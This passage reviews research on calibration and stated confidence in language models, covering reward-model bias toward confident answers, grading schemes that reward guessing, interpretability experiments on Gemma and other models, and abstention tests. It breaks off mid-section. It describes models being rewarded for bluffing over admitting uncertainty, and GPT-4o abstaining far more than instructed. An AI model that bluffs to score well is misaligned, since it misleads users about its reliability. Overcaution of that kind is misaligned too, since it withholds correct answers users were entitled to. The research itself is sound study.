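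Other evidence on supervised fine-tuning is mixed. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images, including two versions of LLaVA, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and average confidence rose, and calibration improved on more question sets than it worsened on. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. Both results are consistent with the theory, because minimising the loss on one set of examples gives calibration only on questions like those examples. A model fine-tuned on easy questions with confident answers may also answer hard questions confidently.

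### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model. Developers train it on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. They then train the language model to write answers that score well.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether such scores depend on the confidence attached to an answer. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line with a confidence score. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. The prompt explained what the scale meant. The researchers then compared the rewards in three arrangements:

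- the same preferred answer with a high score and with a low score
- the same rejected answer with a high score and with a low score
- the preferred answer with a low score against the rejected answer with a high score

In the first two comparisons, the reward models consistently favoured the answer with the high confidence score, although the answers were otherwise identical. This is reasonable when the answer is good, but not when it is bad, because a low score is then more accurate. In the third arrangement, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without confidence scores. The main test used one separate reward model and one DPO model, which researchers can also use to score answers.

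Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions and a confidence scale from 0 to 10. The stated confidences were spread over much of the scale before training and were mostly near the top afterwards. When the researchers ran RLHF themselves, it generally raised accuracy but also raised ECE and lowered AUROC. The drop in AUROC matters more to a user because subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence can't reverse it.

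The prompts in that standard RLHF run included no request for a confidence score, so the reward model would rarely have had one to reward. Its bias toward high numbers therefore can't be the whole explanation. A more general bias toward assured wording may have carried over to the numbers, though the experiment didn't test this.

A second comparison gives better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. The researchers trained two sets of language models on the same prompts, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. One set used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version retrained to prefer low confidence on rejected answers. The second set was better calibrated. Since the reward model was the intended difference, its bias probably caused at least part of the overconfidence.

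### Why calibrated models still give false answers

A model with good semantic calibration can still make things up. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its semantic confidence in each date is about 0.3%, and each date is correct about 0.3% of the time, so the model is well calibrated. But a user who asks once gets a specific date that is almost certainly wrong, and nothing in the text indicates that the model would give a different one next time.

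*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a theorem about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A calibrated base model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the theorem.

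A model can avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then no longer match its training text, in which people do state birthdays. Some loss of the base model's calibration is therefore desirable, because an assistant that declines to guess is more useful as a source of information, even though it predicts text less well.

### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has failed to teach models to decline more often because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam.

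For example, suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 unanswered and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 28 and the first would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains some false claims. They argue that adding a few tests for false claims would not solve the problem as long as the tests that dominate the rankings penalise expressions of doubt.

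Instead, they propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty should be 3, but the paper gives 2, which corresponds to a target of two-thirds. An evaluator can vary the target and check whether the model answers and declines when it should, without asking it to write a probability. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

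The calculation is correct, but how much it explains is open to dispute. It concerns how people score finished models, so it affects the models only if developers train towards these scores or use them to choose between versions. That is plausible, but the paper's only evidence is the incentive and the list of tests. The paper doesn't report training the same model under two grading rules to measure the effect.

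The argument also does little to explain stated confidence. A grader who looks only at the answer gives the same mark to "7 March, 20% sure" and "7 March, 95% sure", so right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward a model for stating the higher number. The argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but the reward-model bias better explains why it sounds so sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the grading argument but lists other sources of overconfidence, including fine-tuning that concentrates probability on fewer answers and models' inability to distinguish missing knowledge from an ambiguous question.

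It is also uncertain whether a new scoring rule would be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Ghosh and colleagues told small models that they would lose two points for a wrong answer, but the models' choices to answer or pass had little to do with their stated confidence. These results don't refute the proposal, since developers had not trained the models under such a rule, but they show that adding the rule to a prompt doesn't by itself make a model follow it.

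Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to find the answer.

### Calibrated answers and stated confidence

The theory of semantic calibration covers how often a model gives each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude stated confidence from it, and their argument doesn't easily extend that far, because pretraining loss is lowest when the model writes "90%" as often as people did in similar passages. If the people who wrote "90%" were right only half the time, a model that predicted their text perfectly would be just as overconfident as they were.

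*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured both kinds of confidence in the same base models. Besides recording the probabilities of the answer letters, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn and obtained a confidence in it, either as P(True), the token probability that the option is correct, or as a written percentage. The ECEs were:

| Model | Base, letter | Base, P(True) | Base, stated | Assistant, letter | Assistant, P(True) | Assistant, stated |
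|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 |

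Every base model's stated confidence was much worse calibrated than its letter probabilities, and post-training made both worse. Because one option in four is correct, a model that wrote "25%" every time would have an ECE of 0, and one that always wrote "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75. Several of the assistants had an ECE close to 0.75. These values are not comparable with results from tests that measure confidence only in the model's chosen answer, such as those in which Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated answers.

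The comparison with letter probabilities is somewhat unfair to stated confidence. Raising the probability of one letter lowers the other three, while a model that judges each option separately can write "90%" for all four. But P(True) also came from judging the options separately, and for every base model it was better calibrated than the written percentage. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the ECE was 0.043 for the probability of "True" and 0.521 for the written percentage.

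## What happens inside a model when it states its confidence?

A model appears to form at least part of its confidence in an answer as soon as the answer is complete, before anyone asks for a number. The main evidence is that when researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's activations just after an answer, its stated confidence changed too. But this stored signal may not be accurate, and in experiments on smaller models, stated confidence had little connection with an internal signal that predicts accuracy well.

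### How researchers look inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B. At every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers, the activations for that token. The last layer's activations at the last token determine the probability of each possible next token. Information moves between tokens by attention, which lets each token draw on the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones.

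This one-way rule helps researchers work out when a computation happens. Suppose a prompt contains a question, the answer "Michio Sugeno", a line break, and then a request for the model's confidence. The activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the request. If altering those activations systematically changes the stated confidence, the model computed some of the information behind that confidence before it reached the request.

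Researchers combine several techniques, because each answers a different question:

- Probing shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.
- Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the activations and checks whether the output changes. A direction for confidence can be the average activations for high-confidence answers minus the average for low-confidence ones.
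- Patching first damages the input so that a behaviour disappears, then restores the original activations at one token in one layer. If the behaviour returns, those activations carry enough information to produce it.
- Ablation, or noising, replaces the activations at one token with an average over many questions. If the behaviour changes, the model was using what was there.
- Attention blocking stops one token from drawing on another, which shows the route that information takes.

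### On request or in advance?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these techniques to compare two hypotheses. Under the "just-in-time computation" hypothesis, the model assesses its answer only when the prompt asks for its confidence. Under the "cached retrieval" hypothesis, the model assesses its answer automatically, stores the result and looks it up later.

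Gemma first answered TriviaQA questions and got 77% right. The researchers then showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so Gemma wrote its phrase right after the colon. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

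The researchers made a steering direction by comparing 25 answers that Gemma had called "Almost certain" with 25 that it had given "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but it worked best there in later layers, 30 to 35. This order fits cached retrieval, in which the confidence is ready at the line break before it reaches the place where Gemma writes it.

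Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the line break or at the colon just before the answer, where the activations produce the answer's first token. It worked at the last token of the answer, but the researchers left that token out of most of their analysis because it is part of the answer.

For the patching test, the researchers took answers that Gemma had been confident about and replaced the answers' tokens with averages from other questions. This lowered Gemma's stated confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. If the replacement had lowered a confidence of 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the activations at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but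 this result is not very informative, because those activations directly produce the written phrase.

The line break might hold only a copy of the answer, which the model assesses at later tokens. To test this, the researchers moved the line break's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's confidence in a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised its confidence in the low-confidence answer. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect. The activations therefore carry information about confidence that still has an effect when moved to a different question and answer.

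Ablating the line break only partly disrupted stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over several layers or that the model can get it in other ways.

### The route from answer to number

When the researchers blocked attention from the final colon to the question and answer, the first token of Gemma's reply changed about 10% of the time, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. So Gemma doesn't seem to reassess the answer at the colon.

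The next experiment used a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of the digits, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

With the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them can pass the information on. But these tokens also come after the request begins, so the model could assess the answer at some of them, and one result suggests that it does. When the researchers blocked every later token from drawing on the answer, 70% of replies changed. When they let only the line break draw on it, 40% still changed. The line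 break therefore supplied a good part of the information, but the replies also depended on other tokens' access to the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route, though not the only one. Their experiments are strong evidence that a stored signal contributes to stated confidence, but weaker evidence that it accounts for most of it, since restoring the line break recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence. The prompt also began with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given earlier, which may have hinted that an assessment was coming.

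Any such intervention might also change the model's confidence by pushing the activations outside their normal range and disrupting the model generally. At the stronger of its two main settings, steering did move the activations slightly further than they usually vary between questions. But a push of the same size at the next token had no effect on confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

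The main results held when the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, or tested a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching and swapping at the line break also worked in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, but ablation had no effect. Probes found information about confidence throughout Magistral's written reasoning, increasing towards the end, so the model could probably use that information instead of what was stored at the line break.

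### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal merely summarizes the answer's token probabilities. They used six measures of those probabilities: the average, lowest, highest and variance, plus the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activations at the line break in layer 40 explained another 38%.

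The exact figure depends on the probe's settings, and a separate analysis with different settings put the total at about 75%. Either way, stated confidence contains much information that the token probabilities don't. It is also fairly stable. Gemma's stated confidence the first time it answered a question explained 40% of the variance in its stated confidence the second time.

The researchers interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at picking out right answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra variance could come from things unrelated to accuracy, such as a tendency to state high confidence on certain topics.

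### Detecting and correcting errors

A model that stores an assessment of its answer may be able to notice its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this on 7,227 trivia questions. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers, asked it to write "Y" or "N" to indicate whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

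Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its second answers raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.737), but token probability did not (0.481). Over all answers, a probe at the line break predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was right. A high AUROC here does not mean that the verdicts are accurate. Gemma endorsed 68% of the wrong answers, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would endorse them too.

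A model could detect that its answer is probably wrong using only the probabilities that produced it. If the most likely answer has a probability of only 30%, it is probably wrong, although the probabilities can't favour a different answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model with only this information couldn't detect errors because the chosen answer always has the highest probability. Token probability did not predict Gemma's verdicts on wrong answers, which is better evidence that the model makes a separate assessment.

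A model can also notice an error without being able to fix it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but only about a third of the changes in either group led to a right answer. Neither stated confidence nor any other output predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did slightly better than chance in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.614 on 856 changed answers, and reached 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The activations may therefore contain some information about whether the model knows a better answer.

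Patching had a larger effect on Gemma's verdicts than on its stated confidence. Replacing the answer with averages lowered d′, which measures how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, but ablating the last token of the answer greatly impaired the verdicts in earlier layers. In layer 27, ablating both impaired them more than ablating the answer token alone. The line break therefore seems to hold a copy of information that Gemma can also get from the answer.

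### What the token probabilities measure

Token probabilities can still carry information about the evidence for an answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that accept images as well as text. They used a theory that neuroscientists developed to study confidence in animals.

In one task, the model judges which of two patches has the higher contrast. The theory assumes that an image provides evidence of strength Δ for the correct side, and that the model's internal evidence is:

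d = Δ + ε

Here ε is noise. The models always give the same output for the same image, so the noise in these tests comes from irrelevant details of the image. The observer in the theory chooses the correct side if d is above zero, and should be more confident the further d is from zero.

The theory predicts, unusually, that as the images get easier, confidence will rise for right answers but fall for wrong ones. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If Δ increases from 0.5 to 2, the average distance of d from zero rises from 1.01 to 2.06 for right answers, but falls from 0.64 to 0.37 for wrong ones. On an easy image, an error requires a lot of noise, and even then d usually falls only just below zero.

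The researchers measured the gap between the two answers' logits, the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 on tasks involving contrast, size and shape. The predicted pattern appeared in every usable combination of model and task except one, where the gap for wrong answers stayed flat instead of falling. It also appeared when Qwen and one Gemma model judged which of two cities had more people, even though Qwen was right only 62% of the time.

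On these simple choices, the logit gap behaves like a measure of evidence. It is unclear whether this extends to harder tasks. When Qwen and Gemini answered questions about several objects in a blurred scene, answers with a larger gap were still more likely to be correct, but the gap for wrong answers did not shrink as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this result against the theory, because they can't say what it should predict when blur removes evidence without favouring either answer.

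The gap also predicted when Qwen would decline to answer. On the contrast task, the researchers told the model to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, far too many, since 91.2% of those were correct. The answers it kept were more accurate, at 99.95% correct. In related work, the group steered a model's confidence to change how often it declined.

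### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model may contain a good estimate of its accuracy but not use it when stating its confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

One study used two prompts, one asking only for a solution and the other asking only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem. The researchers measured accuracy by having the model attempt each question 50 times, then trained one probe to predict the share of right answers and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, even with the prompt that asked only for a solution.

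Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that models are overconfident because they fail to read out information they already have.

A cosine near zero is not enough to establish this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. A model could also estimate its accuracy along one direction and copy the result exactly to an orthogonal one, so that the values along the two were perfectly correlated. The paper's other tests are more persuasive. Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity and removed each set from the activations in turn. Removing the accuracy directions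 left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation they could find between the two sets was at most 0.40 and usually lower.

Another result is harder to interpret. The researchers calculated each direction as a difference between averages, as in steering, instead of using probes. The cosine between the directions reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for a confidence and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But that prompt asked for the confidence first, and their main measurements came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have interfered. The request to solve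 the problem may have lowered the cosine, but the experiment doesn't show how.

Miao and Ungar then steered stated confidence to match the accuracy probe. Their method has four steps:

- The probe reads the activations at the end of the question and predicts the model's chance of answering correctly.
- On a separate set of questions, the researchers measure the average confidence that the model states at each steering strength.
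- For each new question, they choose the strength that should produce the probe's prediction.
- The model states its confidence under that amount of steering, in a separate run from the one in which it solves the problem.

They tested the method on competition mathematics. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, steered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
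| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The paper describes this as an improvement of four to seven times, but its figures give a wider range. The results show that stated confidence can be controlled precisely enough to improve calibration. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, reporting the probe's prediction directly, so it doesn't establish that steering is the best way to use the probe. The steered number is an average over 50 replies and applies to the question, not to a particular answer.

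These results are compatible with a stored signal in Gemma, because the smaller models rated questions before answering them and so had no answers to assess. Gemma's signal also influences stated confidence whether or not it is accurate.

### Reading confidence from the reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that a model has to write out the alternatives before it can state its confidence, and that the stated confidence summarises what it wrote rather than reporting a hidden estimate. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, on 270 questions. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or adding "Wait," to make it continue.

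The AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.56, barely above chance, with no reasoning to 0.88 with long reasoning. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, even though accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 53%.

They then gave the reasoning alone to a separate model, which predicted DeepSeek's final answer and how certain it would be. If the reasoning about Charles Babbage's birthplace goes from Cambridge to London and back, the separate model might give Cambridge 90% and London 10%. The separate model's confidence was similar to DeepSeek's own and about as reliable.

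This shows that the written reasoning contains enough information to produce the stated confidence, but not that DeepSeek used that reasoning to produce it. The model might have formed an internal estimate that influenced both the reasoning and the number. A better test would change the alternatives in the reasoning and check whether the stated confidence also changed.

The claim that no hidden estimate exists is also too strong. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 without any reasoning, and Miao and Ungar used probes to find information about accuracy that the models did not report. DeepSeek may have done badly because the test made it skip the reasoning it was trained to rely on. Magistral's results suggest how the two accounts could be compatible, since its activations carried more information about confidence as the reasoning went on.

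### Tracing confidence to the training text

A model may also state a number because similar numbers followed similar requests in its training text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, developed a method called TracVC to look for this. TracVC requires access to a model's training data, so they mainly used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish that data.

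For each question, TracVC retrieves ten training examples that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a confidence and the model's reply. It then estimates how much each example influenced the reply by comparing the change to the model that would make the example more probable with the change that would make the text with the stated confidence more probable. The more alike the changes are, the greater the estimated influence.

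The method then compares every example in the first group with every example in the second, and divides the first group's wins by the second's. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, so examples about the question's subject won about 59% of the comparisons. For OLMo2-13B it was 0.78, so they won about 44%. The larger model's confidence seemed to be influenced more by text about confidence in general than by text about the subject. Xia and colleagues suggest that such a model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

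The evidence for this is limited. TracVC finds examples by shared words, so it can miss relevant text with different wording, and the researchers warn that estimates for single examples are noisy. A more serious problem is that the ratios hardly changed, at 1.41 and 0.75, when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may mean that the method mostly measures what influenced the model's handling of the question, the answer and the request, and reveals little about why the model wrote 90% instead of 60%.

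## Is a stated confidence evidence, or only a way of speaking?

A stated confidence is evidence about an answer if seeing it should change how likely we think the answer is to be right. By that standard, most current models' stated confidence is evidence, though often weak. But recent experiments suggest that in several models, it predicts what the model will do with an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

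### Four tests of a useful report

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. It writes "90%" beside 48 of the right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 64 answers marked "90%", 48 are right, or 75%. The stated confidence is too high, but it is still evidence, because it should raise a reader's estimate that the answer is right from 60% to 75%. If the model had instead written "90%" beside 32 of the wrong answers, 48 of the 80 marked answers would be right, which is 60% again. The "90%" would then be only a way of speaking, because it would be equally common among right and wrong answers.

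A useful report has to do more than this on a single set of questions. It should pass four tests:

- It predicts whether answers are right on new questions.
- It depends causally on the model's internal state, so that changing the state changes the report.
- It adds information to cheaper signals, such as token probability or the difficulty of the question.
- It supports better action, for example by helping a model or a person choose which answers to withhold.

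A clinical thermometer passes all four tests. Its maker checks it against known temperatures, its sensor responds to heat, it is more accurate than a hand on the forehead, and a nurse can use it to decide whether to treat a fever. The thermometer doesn't need to feel anything to provide evidence of a fever, and a stated confidence can likewise be evidence whether or not the model has anything like a feeling of doubt.

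A measure can respond to a quantity without being accurate about it, and passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A thermometer above a radiator responds to heat but gives the wrong temperature for the room. The calendar date predicts outdoor temperatures fairly well, but it doesn't respond to today's weather, so it can't warn of an unseasonal frost. Similarly, a model whose stated confidence depends only on the subject of the question could be well calibrated on average, but its confidence wouldn't indicate when a particular answer was wrong.

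### The imitation objection

The main objection to treating stated confidence as evidence is that a model learns from human text how people express confidence, not how often the model itself is right. People who wrote "I'm 90% sure" were describing their own knowledge. The TracVC study of OLMo's training data gives this objection limited support.

The objection may be right about where the numbers come from, but they could still be informative. A junior doctor may learn to write "probably benign" by copying senior colleagues, and a hospital can still check those reports against biopsy results to see how often they are correct. If the phrase reliably goes with benign results, it is evidence, however the doctor learned it. The same check can also show that a carefully calculated number is unreliable.

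The origin of a stated confidence helps show where it may fail. If a model's confidence imitates human confidence, it should work best where the model finds the same things hard as people do, and worse where their abilities differ, as in counting the words in a novel. An evaluator who suspects imitation should test questions of that kind before relying on the numbers. Lin and colleagues trained and tested GPT-3 on arithmetic for this reason.

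### Does confidence affect whether a model answers?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test. For the Rosenblatt award question, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the paper's spelling), Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 questions in the main tests.

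The study had four phases:

1. The model chose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of its choice, and in a separate call asked for its confidence as one of ten phrases.
2. The model received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations and measured how often it abstained.
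4. The model had to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%.

The token probabilities were corrected for overconfidence using a separate set of 1,000 questions. The correction divides the logits by a constant, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in its confidence, measured by its token probability in the first phase, lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also tried to predict abstention from the question's difficulty, how closely its wording matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and a numerical summary of its content. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

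To find the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, they fitted a curve:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c))

Here c is the confidence, and the curve crosses 50% at c = −b₀/b₁. The paper reports an implicit threshold of about 77%, but its supplementary tables make that figure less certain. With confidence as the only predictor, b₀ is 2.746 and b₁ is −4.871, which gives a threshold of 56%. The fit that includes the other predictors gives about 77% when difficulty and the Wikipedia measure are at their averages. Two fits to the same decisions should cross 50% at nearly the same confidence, and the paper doesn't explain why these don't. Thresholds also varied between models, with Qwen's at 67.5% and Gemma's at 38.4%.

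Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only a little, from 63.7% in the first phase, when it had to answer every question, to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it did equally well on those chosen questions in the first phase, it had correctly answered about 60% of the questions it later declined. Its decisions to abstain depended on its confidence, but they removed almost as many right answers as abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have.

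In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. According to the fitted model, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of 46%. If it had followed the instruction exactly, it would have answered at thresholds up to 80%. At thresholds above about 82%, it would usually abstain even with 100% confidence.

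The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore follow such a rule when the wording is selected for that purpose, but it may not follow one that is worded in an ordinary way.

### What the steering experiment settles

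To make Gemma's steering direction, the researchers compared the model's activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. They then tested 500 other questions, adding or subtracting this direction at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma wrote its choice.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The activations before the answer therefore causally affect whether Gemma abstains.

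But it is less clear that these activations represent confidence in the answer. The researchers ranked the questions by a margin:

margin = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

They also recorded the activations in the second phase, when Gemma could already abstain. In the high-confidence group, Gemma assigned an average probability of 0.64 to its chosen option and 0.12 to abstaining. In the low-confidence group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The steering direction therefore reflects both how strongly Gemma favoured its answer and how close it was to abstaining. Pushing Gemma towards the activations from questions on which it nearly abstained could make it abstain even if those activations were unrelated to its chance of being right.

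Kumaran and colleagues say they made this choice to steer the representation that Gemma uses when it makes the decision. All 50 examples ended in a real answer, so the comparison was not simply between answers and abstentions. These points make it more plausible that the direction measures confidence, but it still reflects the tendency to abstain.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which divides a causal effect among the routes it might take. They attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to a change in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

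This analysis doesn't remove the difficulty, because it measures the change in confidence with the same margin. Gemma always wrote its most probable choice, so it abstained whenever the margin was below zero. Suppose the best real option has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25 (Gemma's averages without steering), so the margin is 0.12. If steering lowers the margin by 0.20, it becomes −0.08 and Gemma abstains by definition. A change in the margin would therefore explain most of the abstentions, however steering caused them.

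A better test would steer the model with a direction recorded before it could abstain, and check separately whether the steering changed its confidence in the answer. The accuracy figures are another reason for caution, because steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered under the strongest push towards low confidence, compared with 53.7% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

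### Confidence as readiness to commit

The main experiments in the abstention study used token probabilities, and a further analysis compared these with stated confidence. The first two columns of figures below show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. The last three show how well it predicted abstention in the second phase, using a measure of fit that is 0 for a fit no better than a constant prediction and 1 for perfect prediction. All three include the controls for difficulty and content, which alone scored between 0.034 and 0.084.

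| Model | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated | Abstention, token probability | Abstention, stated | Abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying right answers, but it predicted abstention about as well as token probability did. The two measures together predicted abstention better than either alone. Correcting the stated values on separate questions lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.266 to 0.001 but left its AUROC unchanged.

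Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated this difference directly. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told that it would later be able to abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain. The study compared how well the stated confidence predicted two outcomes on the same questions:

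gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

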